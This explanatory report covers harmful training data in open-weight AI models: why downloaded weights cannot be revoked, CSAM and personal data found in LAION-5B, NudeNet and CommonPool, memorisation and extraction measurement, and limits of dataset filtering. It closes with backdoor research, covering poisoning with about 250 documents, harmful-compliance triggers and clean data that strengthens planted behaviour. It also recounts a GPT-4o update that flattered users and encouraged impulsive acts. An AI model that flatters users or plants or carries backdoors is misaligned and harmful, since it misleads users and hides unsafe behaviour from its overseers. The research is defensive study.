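# Harmful training data in open-weight AI models: what can be done after release

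## What does revoking something require, and why do downloaded weights lack it?

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with a strong enough computer can download the model and use or alter it without asking permission. Developers sometimes learn only after publication that the training data contained abuse images, private records, working passwords or dangerous technical knowledge. If a model runs solely on the developer's servers, the developer can change it or switch it off within a day or so. The developer can't do this to copies on other people's machines, so any remedy has to work around them.

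### Weights, copies and copies of copies

A modern AI model is a program built around a very large set of numbers called weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples, known as the training data. For a large language model, these examples run to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). That is too much for any staff to read, so automated filters do most of the sorting. Filters make mistakes, and a mistake may be discovered only when the model is already in use.

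A hosted model stays on its developer's servers. Users exchange text with it through an app or a programming interface and never hold the weights. Bengio and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, reaches its users as a set of files. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, although people often call such models "open source". If the data turns out to be the problem, outsiders who hold the weights usually cannot inspect it, so they must rely on the developer's account or infer what the data contained from the model's output.

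Many people who download a model then change it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, at a small fraction of the original cost. They may compress it to fit a smaller machine, convert it to another file format, or merge it with a second model by blending the two sets of weights. Merging takes very little skill. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that it can require only choosing the proportions of the blend, on consumer hardware, and that roughly 30% of the models on one public leaderboard were merges. All these operations produce derivative models, each of which keeps some or most of what its parent learned.

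Open-weight models have a great many derivatives. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026). The site's own August count, quoted by Constellation Research, found 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, with about 180 to 210 new ones arriving every day. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's figure is above 300,000; Hugging Face counts only the models on its own site. Nobody keeps a reliable record of which models derive from which. Uploaders may name the parent model or leave the field blank, and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* cites a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parent. A developer who discovers something terrible in a base model therefore cannot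 list all of its descendants or contact all of their owners.

### Issuer, signal, checker

Revoking something means making every existing copy of it stop working. This requires an issuer with the authority to declare the thing invalid, a list or signal that carries the declaration, and a checker that consults the list or signal each time someone uses a copy and blocks the use if the thing has been declared invalid.

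Cancelling a stolen bank card shows how the parts work together. The owner calls the bank, which is the issuer, and the bank marks the card number as cancelled. That record is the signal. When the thief next tries to use the card, the shop's terminal checks with the bank's system, which refuses the payment. The bank doesn't need to find the thief or change the card itself, and any clones the thief had made would be refused too.

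If any one of these parts is missing, a stolen card can still be used. Without the issuer, no one has the authority to cancel the number, however many shops the owner complains to. Without the list, the bank knows about the theft but the shops don't. Without the checker, the card still works even if the bank has done everything right. Before electronic terminals, banks sent shops printed booklets of cancelled card numbers, and a shop assistant who didn't check the booklet would hand over the goods. Even then, the system had the advantage that the shop, not the thief, was responsible for checking.

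Someone who downloads a model's weights also controls the machine that would have to check whether they had been revoked. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* is available on Hugging Face as a 196-gigabyte folder, and OpenAI's help pages list several common programs, including vLLM, Ollama and llama.cpp, that will run the model on a machine the user manages. Such a program loads the weights into memory, takes in the user's text, does the arithmetic and displays the result. None of these steps requires a message from OpenAI or a network connection. OpenAI, as the issuer, could publish a notice tomorrow declaring the model invalid, but no program on the user's machine would look for it, and if one did, the user could delete the code that performed the check.

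Researchers have tried to build the checker into the weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes "active locking", in which a model runs properly only with a secret. The paper's own scheme keeps the most important weights inside a protected area of the processor. Fine-tuning degrades earlier locks of this type because it changes the locked weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) discusses a related method that would encrypt the weights, and describes such approaches as promising but early-stage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that nobody has yet demonstrated encryption or key schemes at the scale of the leading models. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) has the narrower aim of making fine-tuning expensive while leaving everyone free to run the model.

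A working lock would allow revocation only if the model had to request permission at every use. If the user receives the key once and keeps it, the developer cannot later refuse access. But a model that cannot answer without its developer's server is close to being a hosted one. The lock also has to be in place at release, so it cannot help with the millions of copies already released without one.

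Several other remedies are easy to confuse with revocation, and they differ in how they affect copies people have already downloaded.

| Term | What happens | Effect on a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | A check at each use refuses every existing copy | The copy stops working, provided a checker exists |
| Withdrawal | The supplier stops supplying the product | None |
| Recall | The supplier gets back or disables copies that users already have | The copy goes out of use, if the supplier can find it or its holder cooperates |
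| Takedown | A hosting site removes the model from its pages | None, though new copies become harder to find |
| Patching | The developer issues a corrected version | None until the holder chooses to install it |

Product law defines withdrawal and recall more narrowly than ordinary usage does. In the ordinary sense, a recall depends on knowing where the copies are or on their holders coming forward. Revocation requires neither, which is why its absence matters so much for a file that anyone can copy in minutes. In news reports, "pulling" an open-weight model can only mean withdrawal or takedown.

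### One company, two releases

OpenAI ran into both situations within a few months in 2025. In the first, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a post of 29 April in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow.

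ChatGPT had some 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin, and none of them had to do anything. Their messages went to servers that OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI chose which set of weights would answer them. The issuer, the signal and the checker were all inside one firm. The fault came from how OpenAI had rewarded the model during training, not from illegal or secret data, but OpenAI could have switched weights in the same way if a model had recited medical records. Switching could not take back what the model had already told people, and it worked only while the weights stayed on servers OpenAI controlled. Thieves could in principle copy a hosted model's weights and run them elsewhere, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

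On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model, its first open-weight language models since 2019, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm and that OpenAI would then be unable "to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could reverse, with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which it could not have reversed. By their count, gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month. Download figures are a poor guide to the number of people involved, since an automated system may fetch the same files many times, but this hardly matters for reversal because a single surviving copy can be used to make any number of others.

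Some of those other copies are public. Red Hat AI's *gpt-oss-120b* page is a mirror, a copy of the files posted by someone other than the developer. 66ton99's *gpt-oss-120b* is a version in another software format, and its notes say it was made from a copy that LM Studio had already converted once. If OpenAI deleted its own page, both of these would remain, as would every private copy. Nobody has shown that gpt-oss-120b needs reversing, but if it did, OpenAI would lack the means it had with GPT-4o. It could not even make the quick Sunday-night repair, because whoever runs an open-weight model writes the system prompt.

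The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) states that once weights are public, there is no way to carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the existing copies. A hosting site can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but a motivated person can find a copy posted or stored elsewhere. The report adds that the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version but can't be sure that users will adopt it.

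Users may keep a faulty model even after a corrected version is released. Some never hear of the update, and because the lineage of most models is undocumented, some do not know that theirs is derived from the faulty one. A business that has fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat the work on the new one and test it again. A person who wants the old model because of its fault will keep it. A patch therefore protects people who are willing to install it, which helps somewhat against accidents but very little against deliberate misuse.

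The irreversibility of open release is not disputed, but people disagree about how heavily it should count against the benefits. Tse and colleagues wrote their framework at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own open-weight models. They call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They also identify where action is still possible after publication, chiefly at the sites that distribute models and the companies that run them for others. A cloud firm that offers an open-weight model does have a checker for its own customers, because it can stop serving them the model at any time, but this has no effect on people who have already downloaded the files.

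### Five kinds of harmful material

What a remedy has to achieve depends on whom the material hurts, and that varies more than the single phrase "harmful training data" suggests.

- Illegal images are above all child sexual abuse material, or CSAM. The victims are the children in the pictures, and also any child whose likeness someone feeds to an image generator; Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM.
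- Personal data covers such things as medical records, home addresses and private letters. The harm falls on the people it describes, most of whom have no idea that a model learned from it.
- Live secrets are passwords and access keys that still open something. They endanger the owner of the account and everyone whose money or information lies behind it.
- Hazardous knowledge, for instance of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, threatens people who appear nowhere in the data, namely the victims of whoever puts it to use.
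- Planted data consists of examples that an attacker has slipped into the training set so that the model misbehaves on a chosen cue, a flaw known as a backdoor. Those at risk are the model's own users and anyone who builds on it.

A password that comes out of a model does damage only if some server still accepts it, and that server's owner can be told about the leak. An abuse image does harm without a second party having to accept it. Since nobody can recall the weights, what can be done after release depends on which harms people can stop without reaching the copies.

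## What harmful material has been found in training data after the fact?

Investigators have documented harmful material, mostly abuse images and personal data, in several large training datasets. They found it from more than a year to more than six years after the datasets were published, and by then developers had trained models on the data and released some of them. Some counts of the harmful material are much more reliable than others, which matters to a developer deciding what to do about a model already in circulation.

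### LAION-5B

In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a free list of more than 5.8 billion links to pictures on the public web, for training image models. Each link comes with a caption and a few automatic ratings, such as how likely the picture is to be pornographic. The links came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that also contained working access keys. The list doesn't include the pictures themselves, so anyone who wants to train on them has to download them from their original addresses. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image generators, did this with parts of the list.

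People had suspected a problem since at least 2021, when a LAION engineer wrote in a public chat that the group had tried to remove abuse images but could not guarantee that it had caught them all, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). In August 2022 someone reported a worrying caption to Hugging Face, which hosted the list. Seven months later a LAION-5B engineer replied that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) reports that developers had also been flagging some of the images in online forums since April 2023. Nobody had counted the images, however, and in the United States it is a crime for most people, including researchers, to search for or view such images, so those who suspected something had no obvious lawful way to check.

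David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, found child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the training data of generative models. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes the four search methods he combined, none of which required him to look at a picture. He explained the steps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

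Thiel began with the pictures that LAION's software had rated most likely to be pornographic, and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches a picture, reduces it to a short fingerprint called a perceptual hash, and compares this with the hashes of abuse images that investigators have catalogued. Small changes to a picture, such as resizing, barely alter its perceptual hash, so edited copies still match. Thiel recorded the links that matched and passed them to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may lawfully view such material. They removed the false matches and confirmed the rest.

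PhotoDNA accepted only about five queries a second by default. Checking the whole list at that speed would have taken some 37 years, so Thiel needed a way to guess which images to check next. Image models represent each picture as a long series of numbers, called an embedding, and pictures with similar subjects get similar numbers. Thiel searched for the pictures whose embeddings were closest to those of confirmed images. In one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 new candidates to check with PhotoDNA, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

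Matching of this kind finds only images that somebody has already catalogued. To look for uncatalogued images, Thiel used a classifier that estimates how likely a picture is to show abuse, made by the child-safety non-profit Thorn. He sent the highest-scoring links to the Canadian Centre. He also compared exact file fingerprints (cryptographic hashes) with a list held by the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of abuse images and passes them to the police. Any change to a file prevents an exact match, but the comparison takes very little computing.

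Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. He considered this a significant undercount because about 30% of the links he tried were already dead and the catalogues of known abuse images are incomplete. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true figure was two to five times what he had found. When the report came out in December 2023, LAION-5B had been public for at least sixteen months.

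In the report, as 404 Media quotes it, Thiel cautioned that the presence of the abuse images does not necessarily mean that they drastically changed what a model produces. A model that has learned about children from some pictures and about sexual activity from others can combine the two without having seen an abuse image. Thiel thought the images probably still had some influence, and he was particularly concerned about those that appeared in the dataset many times, because repetition reinforces the likeness of a specific victim.

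### Repairing the list

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before the report's publication. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model trained on the data, stayed on its main download page until August 2024. The datasets were hard to fix because, if LAION had deleted only the links to abuse images and published the rest, anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions to find those links.

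The repaired version, Re-LAION-5B, came out on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) says it removed 2,236 suspect links along with about 65 million others that combined a very high pornography rating with suspicious words, so that comparing the old and new lists would not single out the suspect ones. A comparison now turns up roughly 29,000 other links for every suspect one. LAION also offers a stricter version with some 176 million links removed.

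LAION found the 2,236 links by comparing its data with about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that does similar work, plus a further list from Thiel. The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British one 18 and Thiel's 1,714. Many links were on more than one list. In early 2023, LAION had computed an exact fingerprint of every picture to guard against tampering with the dataset, so it could run this check without visiting any of the addresses and could include pictures whose links had died.

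LAION's figure of 2,236 links is a reasonable ceiling for unaltered copies of abuse images that its partners had catalogued by July 2024. LAION goes too far in calling it a strict upper bound and arguing that it refutes talk of many thousands of such images, because exact fingerprints miss resized copies and a list of known images can't reveal unknown ones. Thiel's higher guess covered both. LAION is probably right that many of the links no longer work, since child-protection groups are constantly getting such images taken down.

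LAION urged people who had downloaded the original list to clean their copies using the new one, but it could not force them to. The new list also did not change any model that developers had already trained on the old one.

### NudeNet

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection made a similar discovery in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers used to build software for detecting nudity, including tools for content moderation. NudeNet had been available on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, since June 2019, but no one announced the problem for more than six years. The Centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a search that combined image matching with staff review. The Centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abuse or exploitation material or other harmful images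 of minors. More than 120 of these images show victims already known to the authorities or to child-protection groups, though the number of children may be smaller than the number of images.

That is roughly one image in a thousand, compared with about one link in 2.6 million for LAION-5B. The categories are not quite the same, but that cannot explain such a large difference. NudeNet's compilers collected pictures from adult websites, social media and image hosts specifically because they showed nudity, and evidently did not check them against catalogues of known abuse images. The Centre did not search for uncatalogued abuse images either, so its count is also a minimum.

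The Centre also found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 that its staff examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. After a notice from the Centre, the identified images were removed from Academic Torrents, but the trained classifier and the papers that relied on it do not depend on the images remaining available. The classifier can label images but not generate them, so it is a less direct danger to victims than an image generator trained on the same files would be.

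### Passports, bank cards and CVs

LAION-5B contained private material as well as abuse images. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) notes that the dataset included photographs of children from Brazil and Australia, many of them labelled with names, ages and locations. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to such photographs. LAION judged that only some of the links led to private information but removed every match. One person found their own medical records through the dataset and asked for their removal, but a member of LAION replied that this was up to the website hosting the files.

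*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, the successor to LAION-5B, in more detail. CommonPool appeared in April 2023 and lists 12.8 billion image links and captions drawn from the same web archive. Its compilers had warned that it very probably contained sensitive data, and they supplied software that blurs faces by default. By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets, including CommonPool, more than 2.2 million times.

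In April 2025, two years after the list was published, Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries. They ran text-recognition software on the images so they could search the words in them, such as the print on a scanned form. Then they applied Presidio, a Microsoft tool that flags names, card numbers and other identifying details. Presidio made many mistakes, often flagging random strings of digits as identity numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged items themselves and counted only those they could confirm.

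The images included bank cards showing names and security codes, driving licences, US social security numbers, and passports from various countries, one of them a child's. Another image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption.

A keyword search of one-thousandth of CommonPool found 3,770 possible CVs and cover letters, 3,634 of which could still be downloaded. Researchers discarded the illegible and plainly fictitious ones, which left 805. They then looked for the people online and kept only the 168 documents that shared at least three details, such as a job title, a city and a university, with a public profile. From these, they estimated that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. The true total is probably higher, because many real people have no public profile. Some of the CVs disclosed a disability,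 a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

Hong and colleagues estimate that the face-blurring software, which users can switch off, missed at least 100 million images of real faces. They also note that a model will not necessarily reproduce private details from its training data.

One case suggests why asking websites to delete material achieves little. A social security number appeared in a military document that someone, apparently its owner, had posted on social media. CommonPool linked to a copy of the picture on a second site, so deleting the original post would have left the linked copy online.

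### A million alarms and 4,376 images

In 2025, Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web for known abuse material before training, comparing their fingerprints with a database, and removed everything the software flagged. Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley in a letter of 22 April that the scan had flagged 1,098,047 items and that it had reported all of them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and judged the rest (99.60%) to be false alarms, and Amazon withdrew those 1,093,671 reports.

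This sounds like a broken tool, but a fairly accurate one can produce the same result. Suppose that a collection of a billion pictures contains 4,000 abuse images, and that a scanner finds every one of them while wrongly flagging one innocent picture in a thousand. It will raise 4,000 correct alarms and about a million false ones. The share of alarms that are correct is then

4,000 ÷ (4,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.4%.

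The scanner correctly clears 99.9% of innocent pictures, yet 99.6% of its alarms are wrong because only four pictures in a million are harmful. When this proportion, called the base rate, is so low, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones. Amazon has not said exactly how many items it scanned, but if it was two billion, the software wrongly flagged only about one innocent item in 1,800.

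Amazon had also chosen a loose threshold, so it counted even fairly weak resemblances as matches. This was sensible for cleaning a dataset, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions barely affects the dataset, while missing an abuse image is serious. But it was a poor choice for reporting. In January 2026 the head of NCMEC's reporting line said the reports were unusable because they contained so little about where the material came from, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon has since given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed images where it had them.

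NCMEC's reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick for anything from an image made by a model to one found in training data. NCMEC counted 485,000 such reports in the first half of 2025, about 380,000 of them from Amazon. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, but the press described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by the Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn, traces how this misunderstanding lasted for six months and reached the US Senate. Pfefferkorn first wrote that all 380,000 were known abuse images, as the Bloomberg story seemed to imply, and added an update the next day, after the significance of the loose threshold became clear.

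Thiel largely avoided false alarms by starting with pictures that already had a high pornography rating. Abuse images were far more common among these than on the web at large, so a larger share of his matches would be correct. He then had people who were legally allowed to view the matches confirm them. The 2,218 images on his list without outside confirmation are not necessarily false alarms, but the 1,008 confirmed images are the more reliable count.

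Amazon could quietly drop every flagged file because it had not yet trained on any of them. A developer whose weights are already public would have to ask strangers to delete their copies of the model, so it would first need to know whether the training data contained a million abuse images or 4,376. Even the smaller number is grave, and it is almost twice the number of links that LAION removed.

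### Why the discoveries come from public datasets

Outsiders found the material in LAION-5B, NudeNet and CommonPool because they could download all three. Thiel told Hendrix that his study was possible only because LAION had published its data, and that he expected other image generators to have the same problem to varying degrees. Outsiders cannot download the training data for most open-weight models; LAION names Llama, Mistral and Gemma as examples. If a model has no known problem, that may only mean that no outsider has seen its data.

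Most of what is known about private datasets comes from companies' answers to questions. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that scans of their training data had turned up possible abuse images, which they reported. Meta said it scans too but would not say whether it had found any, and Anthropic said it had made no such reports from its training data. Amazon's figures are unusually detailed, but they come from its own review of files that no outsider can examine.

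Lawsuits may eventually force companies to disclose some of this material. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports a proposed class action in California alleging that Elon Musk's xAI trained its chatbot Grok on abusive images that Grok had generated. The claim is unproven. The plaintiff will probably need a court order to see the training data, whereas Thiel could test his suspicion about LAION-5B within a few months.

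Publishing a dataset also exposes its makers to embarrassment and legal risk that competitors avoid by keeping theirs secret. Marcus Rogers, who studies digital forensics at Purdue University, told 404 Media that "companies just don't want to know." Thiel observed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs may make developers more secretive.

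Even a published list of links becomes harder to audit over time. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample of CommonPool, 21.4% of the links failed, although all of them had worked two years earlier. A model trained in 2023 may therefore have learned from pictures that auditors can no longer retrieve. LAION's stored fingerprints avoided this problem for exact copies. Any developer could keep a similar record of its training files and check it against new lists years later, without keeping illegal pictures. If neither the data nor such a record is available, investigators can examine only the model.

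## Does a trained model still hold the harmful material?

Harmful training material can leave a copy in the weights, which the model will reproduce when prompted in the right way. It can also contribute to a general ability, such as drawing a certain kind of picture, without any single item surviving. Or it can leave no measurable trace. The remedies worth trying depend on which of these has happened. If a model can reproduce a patient's record, changing the model to prevent this would help that patient. If it has learned a dangerous skill, removing one document achieves little, because other documents will have taught the same skill. If the record left no measurable trace, effort is better spent on the dataset and the web page that still contain it.

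### Testing for a copy

Researchers call a training item memorised if they can reconstruct it closely from the weights. They usually test for this by extraction, which means giving the model the first part of a passage from the training data and checking whether it continues with the rest. In a common version, they supply 50 tokens and require the next 50 to match exactly.

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different continuations. Most earlier tests avoided this randomness by making the model pick the likeliest token every time and running it once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead. In one of its examples, the correct continuation contained a single token that the model ranked second. In the one-shot test, the model produced its first-ranked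 token instead and the rest of the continuation was wrong, so the test counted as a failure. With ordinary random sampling, the same model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, or about one in six.

Hayes and colleagues therefore measure p, the probability that a single attempt reproduces the passage. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

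1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that the chance p of success on each attempt is 0.001. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. It is below 100% because some batches of 1,000 will contain several successes and others none. With about 3,000 attempts, the chance rises to 95%.

The developer of a hosted model can keep n low by limiting how many requests each user makes. Nobody can impose such a limit on a person who has the weights. That person can also calculate p without repeated attempts, because the model computes a probability for every possible next token at each step, and they can read these probabilities directly. Multiplying the probabilities of the 50 tokens in the correct continuation gives p after a single pass. If the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, for instance, p is 0.9^50, or about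 0.5%.

The shortcut works only for someone who already has the passage, such as a patient checking a model for their own record. Anyone else would have to generate a lot of text and work out which parts were real, although Hayes and colleagues note that people can often verify items such as phone numbers and card numbers by other means.

### Two hundred books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this measurement to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers are known to have trained on. The researchers computed p at every tenth character of each book and counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%.

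Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but the exceptions were extreme. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, memorised passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and 43% of the book was in passages that the model would reproduce in at least half of attempts. The researchers obtained a nearly exact copy of the whole book by prompting the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and repeatedly feeding its output back in as the next prompt, with some help at the chapter breaks. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Books3, no model's coverage reached 0.4% in the reported comparisons.

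Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3. When a developer reports a low average like this, readers learn very little about how much the model has memorised of any one book or any one person's file, because the average hides exceptions.

To check whether the model could simply have guessed the text, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained the Llama models. Nothing came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear all over the web. In one of these novels, the most likely passage had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. The positive results are therefore hard to explain except as memorisation.

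The negative results are weaker evidence because tests can miss memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B seemed to have memorised about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when tested with 50-token prompts, but nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Tests that require an exact match also miss copies with a word or two changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports substantially more memorisation when these copies are counted.

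Image models can hold copies too. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. Only about a hundred of the 175 million results were near-exact copies of training pictures. The finding still supports Thiel's concern about the abuse images that appeared in LAION-5B many times, because the copied pictures were also heavily repeated in the dataset.

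### Repetition, timing and items that leave no trace

Experiments with books and web pictures are imprecise because nobody knows exactly how often each one appeared in a model's training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training language models in pairs. One model in each pair was trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with extra items mixed in, including book passages and biographies of invented people, each repeated between 1 and 256 times.

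More copies led to stronger memorisation, and the larger models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones. A given number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The finished model had not memorised extra items that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised items confined to the last quarter better than those spread throughout. Two developers could therefore train on the same leaked letter and only one release a model that can reproduce it verbatim.

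A model may retain a faint statistical trace of an item it can't reproduce. Models tend to assign slightly higher probability to text from their training data than to comparable new text, and membership inference is the attempt to detect this difference. Wei and colleagues tested several such methods on the invented biographies, using their largest model. Each score below can be read as the chance that a method, given one biography from the training data and one from outside it, correctly identifies which is which. Guessing would score 0.50.

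| Copies in the training data | Best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 |

The methods work very well on text that appeared dozens of times in a model's training data, but barely work on text that appeared once. A private letter posted on a single web page is close to the worst case. Its author may be able to prove that the letter was in the dataset but have no way to show that it affected the weights.

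The developer also cannot promise that the letter is gone. Wei and colleagues say their tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorised. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning led GPT-4o to reproduce long stretches of books that the standard version had only paraphrased. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it in the same way.

### Abilities built from innocent parts

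A model can also retain the information in a document without its exact wording. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies, and these could still supply the personal details in response to new prompts. A search for matching text would have missed these details.

Image models can also combine things they learned from separate pictures, as Thiel pointed out. Child-safety groups have urged developers to keep pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how well removing all pictures of children protects against this. They could not lawfully or ethically run the experiment on abuse images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. The filter failed if a model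 trained without pictures of children could still draw a child wearing glasses.

Researchers first tried more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. The best found about 94% of them but also flagged 35% of pictures without a child. On a larger dataset of 34 million pictures, the filter they could practically run caught about 87% of the pictures of children and missed an estimated 519,000. They then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets and asked people to judge the results.

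Filtering made the target image only slightly harder to obtain. The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, by the formula Hayes and colleagues use for text. In *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Koltermann (2026) puts the added effort at up to about ten attempts. However, the children in the filtered models' pictures looked at least six years older. A short round of further training removed nearly all of the extra effort and more than half of the age difference.

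A better filter would not have solved the problem. To imitate a perfect one, Creţu and colleagues asked an early version of Stable Diffusion to draw Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. The model could not draw the character from any description they tried. After they trained it further on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 out of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses. They conclude that this kind of filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

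An unavoidable weakness of the experiment is that glasses may not behave like the harmful content. The models were also much smaller than commercial ones, although Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to make the task easier. Filtering also had side effects. When prompted for a "mother", the filtered models drew women who looked older and no longer had babies with them.

These results make it hard to infer a model's training data from its output. An image generator retrained without the known abuse images may still be able to produce such images. Filtering has worked better against hazardous biology, but Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that passes every filter. No theory yet predicts which abilities a given dataset will produce.

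### Planted data

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to behave normally until a chosen cue, called the trigger, appears in a prompt. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical number of documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model barely depends on its size. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted documents designed to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger. 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

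This result is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus dilutes what a model memorises. 250 documents with the same trigger are rather like one item repeated 250 times, and Wei and colleagues could detect items almost perfectly at 64 copies even in their larger corpus. Gibberish is a mild harm, and the models were small by current standards. But in a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared, and again the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

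Adding clean data can even strengthen an unwanted behaviour. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 examples intended to make it reply in German to anyone called Michael. With those examples alone, the model never replied in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. In a test with a more worrying behaviour, the share of misaligned answers after the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

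One proposed explanation is that the clean examples supply a contrast. If every example mentions Michael, the model can learn the odd behaviour without linking it to the name. Once the training data also includes plenty of similar examples with neither the name nor the behaviour, the name distinguishes the two groups. Unrelated clean data did not produce the effect by itself, and adding it to the mixture weakened the planted behaviour.

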